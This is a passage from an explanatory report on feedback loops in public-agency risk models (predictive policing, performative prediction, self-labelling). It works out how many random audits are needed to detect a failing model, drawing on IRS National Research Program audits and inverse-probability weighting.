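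*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a related fault in a system that retrains itself and then resets the confidence threshold above which it decides without a human. The newest labels came disproportionately from hard cases that the system had passed to humans, so the new threshold was based on an unrepresentative sample. On one test dataset, the repair included weighting each label by its probability of being collected. On another, the repair was to set the threshold using cases held back from retraining. On one dataset, even with the best method, accuracy was below the target in 37% of the periods after a damaging change.

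### When selection loops run away and when they settle

North's share stays near 75% when the two districts have equal rates, so no runaway loop develops. Ensign and colleagues prove that one does develop when the rates differ. If the inspector finds a problem on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South, they eventually visit only South.

This convergence can be extremely slow. If both districts start with 100 violations on record and the urn follows its average path, South's share of the record reaches 60% after about 134,000 visits and 90% after about 32 trillion. The feedback loop runs faster when the districts' rates differ more and when old records expire. In Ensign and colleagues' simulation of two Oakland districts, the estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and each record had a 1% chance of expiring each day. The urn converged on sending every patrol to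 the busier district, which should have received 57% of them.

The speed also depends on how strongly visits respond to past findings. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, work out the long-run outcome for a wide range of such rules. Applied to the two districts with equal true rates, their results give the first three rows of this table:

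| How the department divides its visits | North's share at the start | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By the square root of past findings | 63% | Equal shares |
| In proportion to past findings | 75% | Shares set by starting records and luck |
| By the square of past findings | 90% | One district gets nearly every visit |
| Everything to the district with most findings | 100% | North gets every visit |

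A square-root rule also works when the rates are unequal. If they are 10% and 11%, visits settle at a ratio of 10 to 11, which is the division Ensign and colleagues want. A fixed cutoff behaves more like the bottom row, because a small difference in score can mean the difference between a certain inspection and none.

Reports from outside the agency weaken the loop, since residents can complain about a kitchen that no inspector has visited. When Ensign and colleagues gave residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight, the error shrank, but by their formula the busier Oakland district would still get about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) analyses a similar urn in which part of each colour's growth is fixed. Its stability condition implies that under the square rule, two equal districts stay balanced only if outside reports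 supply more than half of all new records.

Relying on complaints assumes that people report problems equally everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used victims' reports instead of arrests. Districts where people seldom reported crime got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate. An inspectorate that relies on complaints would similarly neglect districts where people don't know how to complain.

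Capacity limits can either spread visits out or concentrate them. If North has only 600 restaurants and the department visits each at most once a year, at least 400 of 1,000 visits must go to South, and the department keeps learning about both. But a shortage of staff can concentrate visits. Semsar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and colleagues, who scattered invented crimes at random and sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hotspots appeared within 48 simulated days, and none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues note that the limit of ten areas, rather than the prediction model, may have caused the hotspots.

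Their own study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of staffing, reporting and crime type. It compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both methods showed feedback effects, so replacing the software with a simple map of past crimes would not have removed them. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, but on the last day a crime map based on a year of records did best in six. In some settings the feedback sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of Oakland. The direction of the distortion depends on a city's records, so an agency can't assume it will match a published case.

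Evidence from real patrols is thinner. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is good evidence that the algorithm added little bias in the short run. But the trial didn't follow how patrols concentrated over a long period, and the algorithm and the analysts could have shared a bias if they worked from the same records.

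Deterrence can also reverse a selection loop. Suppose the share of dirty kitchens in a district is 30% minus a fifth of the district's share of visits. North gets 75% of visits, so 15% of its kitchens are dirty. South gets the other 25%, so 25% of its kitchens are dirty. The next 1,000 visits find about 113 violations in North and 63 in South, so North supplies 64% of new findings, less than its 75% share of visits. Its share of visits then falls until the two districts are equal. Deterrence corrects the bad starting records here, but it can also cause other problems.

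### When people respond to the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In inspection, a high predicted risk usually makes the predicted outcome less likely, because it leads to more visits and more care.

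The usual machine-learning setup assumes one fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. A performatively stable point is a model that has the lowest prediction error on the data its own use produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises expected error on D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model produces the same model. For example, suppose a kitchen's chance of a violation is 30% if nobody expects to inspect it, and falls by half a percentage point for each point of predicted risk. The agency starts by predicting 30%, and inspectors find 15%. It retrains and predicts 15%, so visits fall and inspectors find 22.5%. The next predictions are 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, and later ones settle at 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

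*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a stable model as one that appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to. Such a model isn't necessarily the best available. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error once its own influence is counted. Both minimise prediction error, but an inspectorate wants fewer dirty kitchens. A model could settle at a stable rate of 20% dirty kitchens when a different division of visits would have brought the rate down to 15%.

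Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error measure meets certain conditions on its shape. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. Suppose a district's violation rate is 30% when its predicted risk is zero, and falls by 1.2 points for each point of predicted risk. An initial prediction of 10% leads to 18%, then 8.4%, 19.9% and 6.1%, with each swing larger than the last. The agency would send many inspectors to the district one year and few the next.

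Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to stop such swings. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, like the 30% here, and adds a penalty that shrinks every prediction. With a penalty of 0.5 in his formula, the predictions converge on 11.1%. The real rate at that point is 16.7%, so the predictions are stable but too low. Hardt proves that they still have the right pattern across cases when the response is the same everywhere, and that the agency can work out the correct level from two rounds of retraining.

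These results assume that the agency sees outcomes for all kinds of cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* combines both loops and proves that a model retrained only on selected cases can end up as far from the stable point as the range of possible models allows, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to it. The paper proposes assuming the worst plausible outcomes for the unseen cases when retraining. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this came closer to the stable point than four other methods limited to selected labels, including one that reused data from earlier rounds.

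That method needs a limit on how sharply risk can change between similar cases. The researchers acknowledge that this limit can't be determined from the selected cases alone. In one experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, a modest form of exploration.

Retraining can also make a successful model worse. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that a successful clinical tool changes treatment and improves outcomes, so updating it on later records may remove the signals that made it useful. If frequent visits keep a restaurant clean, a model retrained on its clean record may rate it low risk and stop selecting it for visits. The agency can avoid this by recording how often it visited each place and comparing similar places with different visit rates.

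People may also stop appearing in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop, and gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using products that work badly for them. If wrongly flagged claimants stopped applying for a benefit, the department's false alarms would fall and its model would appear to have improved.

### Model outputs that return as labels

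The most direct feedback loop occurs when an agency stores a model's verdict as if somebody had checked it. Suppose the invented agency's software writes "no problem" in the file of every unflagged case, and the agency's analysts later use those files as labels. In year 3, inspectors find 3,000 problems among the flagged cases, and the files list the 95,000 unflagged cases as clean, although 7,000 of them have a problem. Measured against these files, the model's recall is 100% (3,000 of 3,000 problems), but its real recall is 30% (3,000 of 10,000). The agency was better off leaving the fields blank, because its analysts could then see that they couldn't calculate recall.

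A model trained on such files cannot detect the error. In experiments with DNA data, *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) gradually corrupted the training data of several classifiers and found that their predictions broke down at a certain level of corruption. When the experiments started from already corrupted data, the breakdown came at the same level relative to the new starting point. The paper concludes that classifiers treat whatever training data they receive as the truth.

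Intermediate labels carry the same risk. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the UK benefits department trained a model for advance payments on past claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral records a suspicion that an investigation may not confirm. If the model's flags prompt referrals and those referrals become training labels, the model learns to reproduce its own earlier flags. Caseworkers review each flagged claim by hand, but this breaks the loop only to the extent that they judge the claim independently of the flag.

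In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested repeated reuse of model output in medicine. They trained language models on real medical records, had them write new ones, and trained the next generation only on those. Every generation started from the same base model, so any decline came from the data. In the radiology reports, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. The models became more confident in their own text as they got worse at predicting real notes, and the rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%.

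Public agencies' models are unlikely to decline as fast as those in the study by He and colleagues, because few agencies would train a model entirely on its predecessor's output. The study also tested text generators, not models that score cases. But rare findings disappeared first, and a new kind of fraud starts out as a rare finding. Generating more synthetic records didn't prevent the decline, while mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety. An agency can only mix in real records if it knows which ones are real, so each file needs a field stating whether an inspector, a complaint or a model produced the verdict.

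## How many random audits are needed to catch a failing model

Even if an agency stores only genuine inspection findings, it has none for the cases its model passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no other data can fill this gap. They studied filters that choose items for human review, such as a search program that picks documents for a lawsuit.

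Inspecting only flagged cases cannot rule out that every unflagged case has a problem. To show that the model misses fewer problems than that, an agency has to inspect some unflagged cases or make further assumptions.

### What 1,000 random audits show

A lottery picks cases without regard to their scores, their features or a smell that nobody recorded. The share of problems in the sample therefore differs from the share among all unflagged cases only by luck, and the likely size of that luck depends on the number of audits. If inspectors find problems in a share p of n random audits, then

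95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the agency repeated the lottery many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true share.

In year 1, 2,000 of the invented agency's 95,000 unflagged cases have a problem, so 1,000 random audits should find about 21. From that result, the formula estimates that 2.1% of unflagged cases have a problem, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, or 1,150 to 2,840 missed problems. Inspectors also found 3,000 problems in flagged cases, so recall is between 51% (3,000 ÷ 5,840) and 72% (3,000 ÷ 4,150). In year 3, after the new kind of problem has appeared, the same number of audits should find about 74.

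| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in 1,000 random audits | 21 | 74 |
| 95% interval for the problem rate | 1.2% to 3.0% | 5.8% to 9.0% |
| 95% interval for missed problems | 1,150 to 2,840 | 5,490 to 8,570 |
| 95% interval for recall | 51% to 72% | 26% to 35% |
| True recall | 60% | 30% |

The recall intervals are 16 points apart, so the agency would know the model had got worse even though its hit rate is still 60%.

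The formula is an approximation that works badly when the sample contains few problems. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) tested it on simulated legal searches and found that its 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. An exact calculation for the invented agency gives intervals of 50% to 71% and 26% to 35%, so the conclusion holds here.

Small samples can also make a model look better than it is. Webber describes a search that retrieves 2,000 documents and leaves 100,000, with a true recall of 25%. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%. In the invented agency, 100 random audits in year 1 would find no problems about 12% of the time, and the estimated recall would be 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small, because they are less likely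 to find something it missed. Reporting the interval along with the estimate removes most of that incentive.

The agency in this example inspects every flagged case. An agency that can't do that also needs to inspect a random sample of its flagged cases. In Webber's simulations, assigning 20% of checks to flagged cases and 80% to unflagged ones gave close to the narrowest interval for recall.

### How many audits a given fall requires

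The number of audits depends on how precise an answer the agency wants. To estimate the problem rate to within a margin e, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Estimating a recall of 60% to within about five percentage points requires estimating the problem rate to within 0.44 points, which takes about 4,000 audits. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many audits.

An agency that only wants to know whether its model has got worse can often manage with fewer. The relevant quantity is power, the chance that the audits reveal a fall that has really happened. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the problem rate from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% false alarm rate, the agency needs in each of the two years

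n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the false alarm rate and 0.84 to the power. The next table assumes that inspectors keep finding 3,000 problems in flagged cases.

| Recall falls from 60% to | Missed problems | Problem rate in unflagged cases | Random audits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7,000 | 7.4% | 250 |
| 40% | 4,500 | 4.7% | 740 |
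| 50% | 3,000 | 3.2% | 3,600 |
| 55% | 2,455 | 2.6% | 15,700 |

A halving of recall takes relatively few audits to detect, but most inspectorates can't do enough audits to detect a five-point fall. The sample size calculated for the five-point fall is about a sixth too high, because the formula ignores how much of the pool so large a sample uses up. With 1,000 audits a year, the agency would detect a fall in recall to 50% only about 31% of the time.

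The number of unflagged cases hardly affects how many audits are needed unless it is small. An agency with ten times as many cases and the same problem rates would also need 250 audits to detect a halving. A town with 475 unflagged restaurants would need to audit about 160 of them, or a third, so small inspectorates may have to combine their samples or take longer to detect the change.

Standard sample sizes can mislead because people usually quote them with a margin of error for something other than recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers who search large document collections. A sample of that size gives a two-point margin for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, and a sample of 385 gives a five-point margin. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that the margin for recall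 is several times larger, so such a sample may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. In year 1 of the running example, 385 audits would put recall somewhere between 47% and 82%.

South Bend, Indiana, has planned a sample of this modest size. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) describes a language model that the city's partners intend to use to monitor attitudes to homelessness in online posts and other texts. People would check about 200 items per review cycle, at least quarterly when the results feed a public dashboard, and again whenever the model or its instructions change. A category that makes up 5% of items would appear about 10 times in each sample, and by the power formula, reviewers would detect a doubling from one cycle to the next only about half the time. That may be enough to follow broad trends, as the city plans to do, but it would be weak support for individual decisions.

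### When the audits find nothing

Problems can exist even when a random sample of cases shows none. If a share p of cases has a problem, the chance that n audits all find no problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of almost exactly 3 ÷ n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

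The first five sample sizes below come from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, and the last is calculated with the same formula. The right-hand column shows their limit on recall applied to the invented agency.

| Clean audits, with no problem found | Upper limit on the problem rate | Lowest recall if inspectors found 3,000 problems in flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 24% |
| 59 | 5% | 39% |
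| 149 | 2% | 61% |
| 299 | 1% | 76% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 86% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 99.7% |

Recall can be poor even when missed problems are a small share of all cases. If 1% of all cases have a problem and the agency shows that at most 0.5% of all cases are missed problems, it has shown only that recall is at least 50%.

The last row applies to failures that are rare but serious, such as a bridge close to collapse. Suppose one unflagged case in 10,000 is this dangerous, which is about 10 of the agency's 95,000. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 90% of the time. If the model then failed and the number tripled, the sample would still miss all of them 74% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 audits that find no such case, which is six times its yearly inspections, or about 24,600 after adjusting for the limited size of the pool.

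*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes the same sample-size problem in a search for cancer markers, in this case RNA fragments that occur in liver tumours but not in healthy tissue. Under one criterion, 981 candidates seemed to be missing from healthy samples, but only 8 remained after the researchers checked whether they had enough healthy samples to support that claim.

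Choosing cases more cleverly does not avoid this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a minimum number of audits for any method that usually succeeds in ruling out a given number or more of missed problems when there are none, even if inspectors choose each case after seeing the last result. With 5% error rates, ruling out 10 or more missed dangerous cases takes at least about 8,550 audits on average. An agency facing rare, grave failures therefore needs a different kind of evidence. It can run a cheap physical test on every case, or sample for a milder defect that usually comes first. If one case in 100 has the milder defect, a few hundred audits can show whether the model overlooks it, but this helps only if the model treats mild and grave defects alike.

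Random audits also measure the average error rate, which may not show where the errors are. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) compares pairs of models used in place of laboratory tests to choose promising designs. Two similar models had error rates of 24.7% and 25.2% in random audits, but the designs chosen by one never failed and those chosen by the other always did. Testing the chosen designs revealed the difference. Inspectorates already do the equivalent when they visit flagged cases, so they should keep those visits when they add random audits.

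### Spending more audits where uncertainty is greatest

In stratified sampling, the agency divides the unflagged cases into groups and draws a random sample from each. Neyman allocation, the classic rule for dividing audits among the groups, assigns them in proportion to N × S, where N is the number of cases in a group and S is the standard deviation within it (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). If a share p of the group's cases have a problem, S is √(p × (1 − p)). S is largest when half the cases have a problem and close to zero when almost none or almost all do.

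Suppose the agency splits its unflagged cases by risk score in year 1 and has 1,000 audits to spend:

| Group | Cases | Problems | N × S | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 15,000 | 1,400 | 4,364 | 387 |
| Lower scores | 80,000 | 600 | 6,902 | 613 |

Each problem found in the first group represents 39 cases and each one found in the second represents 131, so the agency weights its findings by those numbers. The interval for recall narrows from 51–72% to 53–70%. An unstratified sample would need about 1,470 audits to produce an interval that narrow.

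The gain from stratifying depends on earlier knowledge of where the problems are, which can go out of date. In year 3, the new kind of problem adds 5,000 cases to the lower group. The estimate is still right on average, but its interval for missed problems is about 9% wider than an unstratified sample's. If the agency had trusted its scores more and assigned only 50 audits to the lower group, the interval would be almost four times as wide. Every group therefore needs a reasonable minimum number of audits, especially the one that looks safe. The TS-Neyman algorithm depends less on an old guess because it updates its estimate of each group's variation as results come in and reallocates later audits accordingly.

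Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested ways of choosing which texts humans should label, using 121,070 descriptions of grants in US tax filings to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in grants to universities was for research. Human readers had labelled 651 descriptions, and Koomullil simulated having only some of those labels. One policy spent part of its budget on learning where the software's labels were unreliable, then picked further texts by their dollar value and expected error. With 100 labels, its typical error was 42% smaller than when dollar value alone set each text's chance of selection. The reduction fell to between 9% and 36% when Koomullil used a single reader or a simple majority as the reference, and nearly vanished under one setting of the method. Pure Neyman allocation failed when the software's probabilities were badly calibrated, and its intervals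 were too narrow unless every text kept a minimum chance of selection.

Koomullil also found that choosing a different human reader could move the total by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. The intervals in this section account only for sampling error. An agency with inconsistent inspectors may gain more from improving its checks than from adding more.

### Looking every week without false alarms

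An agency that collects 1,000 random audits over a year will want to look at the results before the year ends. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the agency tested for a change at the 5% level after each of 50 weekly batches, it would have about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in the year.

Sequential tests solve this. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) traces them to work by Abraham Wald in 1945. The invented agency could keep a running score that compares a problem rate of 7.4% (recall of 30%) with the old 2.1%:

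1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each random audit that finds a problem, multiply the score by 7.4% ÷ 2.1%, or 3.5.
3. After each clean audit, multiply it by 92.6% ÷ 97.9%, or 0.9462.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 2.1% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the agency checks it. At 20 audits a week, the agency has 100 results after five weeks. At the year 3 rate, about seven of those audits find problems and the score is 3.5⁷ × 0.9462⁹³, or about 38, which sets off the alarm. At the year 1 rate, about two find problems and the score is 0.05.

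The test is designed to detect a large fall in recall, so it would usually miss a rise in the problem rate to 3.2%, which cuts recall to 50%. Good results also offset later bad ones, so after 40 good weeks, a failing model would need about 30 bad weeks to set off the alarm. The agency can limit this delay by starting a new test each quarter. Raising the threshold from 20 to 80 would then keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% and add a little under two weeks to the wait.

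Confidence sequences are more flexible. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs intervals that are all valid at once, so an agency can check them every week and stop at any time, without guessing the size of the fall in advance.

### Combining many scores with few labels

Random audits are expensive, while a model can score every case for almost nothing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use both without trusting the model. The method takes the average prediction for all cases and corrects it by the average error in the cases that people have checked. A version with a tuning weight, λ, appears in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). For the invented agency it becomes

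estimated problem rate = λ × (average prediction, all unflagged cases) + average of (finding − λ × prediction, audited cases)

Suppose a second model reads all 95,000 unflagged files in year 1 and marks 3,000 (3.16%) as suspicious, of which half really have a problem. Inspectors carry out 1,000 random audits, and by bad luck the sample contains 40 marked files instead of the expected 32. They find 25 problems instead of 21. On its own, the sample suggests a rate of 2.5%, or 2,375 missed problems. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is

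0.5 × 3.16% + 2.5% − 0.5 × 4.0% = 2.08%

or about 1,975 missed problems, close to the true 2,000. The agency knows how many files the model marked in the whole pool, so it can see that the sample was unlucky and adjust for it. Over many samples, 1,000 audits used this way are as precise as about 1,570 without the second model.

The original method sets the weight λ to 1, which here would give a slightly wider interval than the audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness and chooses λ from the data, so poor predictions get little weight. The estimate also stays right on average if the second model fails. If the second model doesn't recognise the new kind of problem in year 3, it adds only about 10% to the value of each audit, but the audits still show that the problem rate has more than tripled.

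Extensions from 2025 and 2026 address how to choose cases for human checks. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a method that samples more of the cases where the model's predictions seem uncertain, but moves back towards equal chances when the model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that can set each case's chance of a human check based on the prices of a model prediction and an expert label.

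*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential test that needs a few true labels in each period and supplements them with many model-made ones. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of the model's average error since launch exceeds the highest plausible value at launch by more than a tolerance. Its limit on false alarms holds even if the model-made labels are poor. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, it raised alarms sooner than a monitor that used only true labels. Monitors that use no true labels can limit false alarms only by assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated, which Zhang and colleagues note is difficult to check.

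With all these methods, an agency can't certify a model using findings that helped build it. If the agency retrains its model on the 74 problems from year 3, the new model will tend to catch those 74, so testing it on them would overstate its recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend a fresh sample for each new version. An agency that wants to certify ten candidate models at the 1% level needs 528 clean audits for each instead of 299, because ten tests give ten chances of a false pass.

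### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

The best-developed objection to random audits comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers. Its *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024) compares taxpayers to "guinea pigs" when the IRS audits them at random to measure compliance and update its selection formulas. Even if their return was correct, they may pay a professional to represent them, spend days finding documents and go through the stress of an audit, while the benefit goes to the tax system as a whole.

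The Taxpayer Advocate Service doesn't want to end the audits. It recounts that when Congress held a hearing on an earlier version of the programme in 1995, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the people audited. The proposal failed, and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits instead. Without them, it could no longer update its formulas. The service concludes that pointless audits of compliant taxpayers probably increased and that audit revenue fell. The IRS brought random audits back about a decade later.

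Random audits add to the burden that targeted inspections already place on clean cases. In year 1, the hypothetical agency visits 2,000 flagged cases that turn out to be clean. Adding 1,000 random audits would disturb 979 more clean cases, an increase of about half. To spare as many clean cases as the audits disturb, the agency would have to use the findings to raise its hit rate from 60% to almost 80%, which is a lot to expect. With 250 random audits, enough to detect a halving of recall, the hit rate would have to rise by only about five points. The burden is therefore a good reason to keep the sample small, but a weak reason to skip random audits altogether.

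It is also a good reason to compensate taxpayers whose random audit changes nothing. The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommends this, and its 2026 proposals to Congress still include the idea. At $3,000 each, compensating 979 such taxpayers would cost about $2.9 million a year. The service also suggests considering a waiver of any extra tax, interest and penalties unless there is fraud, partly because people who have nothing to lose may be more open with the auditor. More openness would improve the labels, but a taxpayer whom a model had flagged for the same mistake would still have to pay.

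### Staff time and the low yield

An inspectorate that is losing staff, as the IRS did in 2025, has a strong argument against random audits, because each one takes an inspector away from a case that is much more likely to have a problem. If the invented agency can make only 5,000 visits and uses 1,000 of them for random audits, it has to drop its 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged cases. If 40% of those cases would have produced a finding, the agency would lose about 400 findings and gain 21 from the random audits, a net loss of about 13% of its yearly total.

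A smaller sample reduces the loss. With 250 random audits, or 5% of all visits, the agency gives up about 100 findings and gains five, a loss of about 3% a year. In return, it has a good chance of noticing within a year if 5,000 more problems start going undetected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such a change is and whether the agency could and would act on it.

A small random sample is there to measure how common problems are, using the number it finds. It is a poor way to catch offenders, as a manager may object, because it finds 21 problems in 1,000 visits when targeted visits find 600. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for catching wrong decisions, and the baseline has to audit each decision with a probability of 90% to keep uncaught errors below 10% without any assumptions. In year 3, about 53 of the 74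 problems the small random sample finds are of the new kind, and the model's 5,000 targeted visits find none of those.

### Chance against suspicion

Some people find random audits unfair even when the burden is light, because a taxpayer picked by lottery, unlike a flagged one, has given the agency no reason for suspicion.

But the reason behind a flag is often weak. Two in five of the invented agency's flags are wrong, and a model can flag people because of where earlier inspectors happened to look, as in the example of the two districts with equally dirty kitchens. Wrong flags also tend to fall on the same people. A clean case whose features don't change may be flagged and visited every year, while an unflagged case in a lottery of 1,000 audits has about a 1% chance of being picked each year, or one audit every 95 years on average. Being picked at random implies no accusation, and nobody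 can avoid it by learning what the model looks for.

Even when everyone has the same chance of being audited, the burden is unequal. A day spent finding documents is harder on a benefit claimant with irregular work than on a company with an accountant, so an agency that wants a fair lottery may need to make its audits lighter for some people or pay them more. Stratified sampling also gives up equal chances. In the example above, the higher-scoring group is audited at a rate of 2.6% and the lower-scoring group at 0.8%. The agency can defend the difference because it reduces the total number of audits, but it can no longer tell the people it picks that everyone had the same chance.

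## Mixing random and targeted audits: the US tax system

The random audits for which the Taxpayer Advocate Service wants taxpayers compensated belong to the National Research Program (NRP), which the IRS started with tax year 2001. The IRS also runs many more targeted audits. The random audits give it findings on returns that no model flagged, which the invented agency lacked. But it has cut the random sample sharply since 2016 and now uses a model to help choose it.

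### Two kinds of audit

In targeted audits, which the IRS calls operational, auditors try to collect unpaid tax and concentrate on the items that look doubtful. In NRP audits, they check almost every line of the return to measure compliance. The IRS has traditionally drawn the NRP sample by sorting returns into groups by income and tax credits claimed, picking returns at random within each group, and weighting the groups so that the sample represents all taxpayers (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

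According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS needs the findings to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses them to estimate how much it overpays in tax credits and to update the models that select returns for audit.

One of those models is the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), a score the IRS has used since 1969. It combines entries on a return into one number that separates returns likely to need a large correction from the rest. TIGTA reports that DIF selected about 29% of the field audits the small business division closed in fiscal year 2023.

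Henderson and colleagues note that the IRS fits DIF only to NRP audits, not operational ones. This protects DIF from the selection loop that kept the inspector in North. If DIF sent auditors to café owners for ten years, the IRS would not use their findings to fit the next version. The drawback is that most of what auditors find never improves DIF.

NRP auditors also miss some underreported tax. The IRS adjusts statistically for differences in examiners' skill, and GAO found that this nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS had not analysed what accounted for the difference. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and regular NRP examiners independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues. The adjustment can't add back tax from issues that regular examiners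 never find. GAO also reports that the NRP has low coverage of incomes above $5 million and hasn't focused on income that passes through partnerships and similar businesses.

The results also arrive slowly. The IRS did not publish its estimate for tax years 2014 to 2016 until October 2022, when it put the average annual tax gap at $496 billion. It then projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021 by assuming that people still complied at the 2014–2016 rates. That projection can reflect economic growth, but it would miss any fall in compliance after 2016.

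### Totals from unequal chances

The NRP doesn't give every return the same chance of an audit, and it doesn't need to. A formula that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 corrects for the differences:

estimated total = sum, over the audited returns, of (unpaid tax found ÷ chance of audit)

This is inverse probability weighting applied to amounts of money. Suppose there are five returns and enough staff for two audits on average. A model gives risky-looking returns a higher chance of an audit, and a separate random draw for each return determines whether it is audited.

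| Return | Chance of audit | Unpaid tax | Counts as, if audited | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $8,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| B | 50% | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| C | 30% | $600 | $2,000 | $600 |
| D | 20% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| E | 20% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | | $11,600 | | $11,600 |

Return A counts as $10,000 in 80% of lotteries and as nothing in the other 20%, which averages out to the $8,000 it owes. Every other return's count also averages out to what it owes, so the estimate is right on average, even though the model misjudged E, which owes more than C but is less likely to be audited.

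The estimate from a single lottery can still be far from the true value. Auditing A and B gives an estimate of $14,000, and auditing C and D gives $2,000. The standard deviation is about $5,000. If every return had the same 40% chance, it would be about $10,200, because the estimate would depend heavily on whether A was drawn. Good scores make the estimate more precise and also raise more money. The audits find $7,780 on average, compared with $4,640 at equal chances.

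An analyst who ignored the unequal chances of audit might multiply the tax found by 5/2, since two in five returns get an audit on average. This estimate would average $19,450, about two thirds too high.

The formula fails when some returns have no chance of being audited. If the IRS always audited A and B, it would collect $10,000 every time but learn nothing about C, D and E. Suppose the owner of E learns to hide more income and now owes $9,000. The audits of A and B would still find $10,000, while the average estimate from the lottery would rise from $11,600 to $19,600. With only five returns, the IRS would probably miss the change in any one year, since the lottery picks E one time in five, but it would detect the change with thousands of returns like E.

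### Collecting now or learning for later

Always auditing A and B is exploitation, which means acting on what the agency already knows. Occasionally auditing E is exploration. Researchers call dividing effort between the two a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that have hardly been tried.

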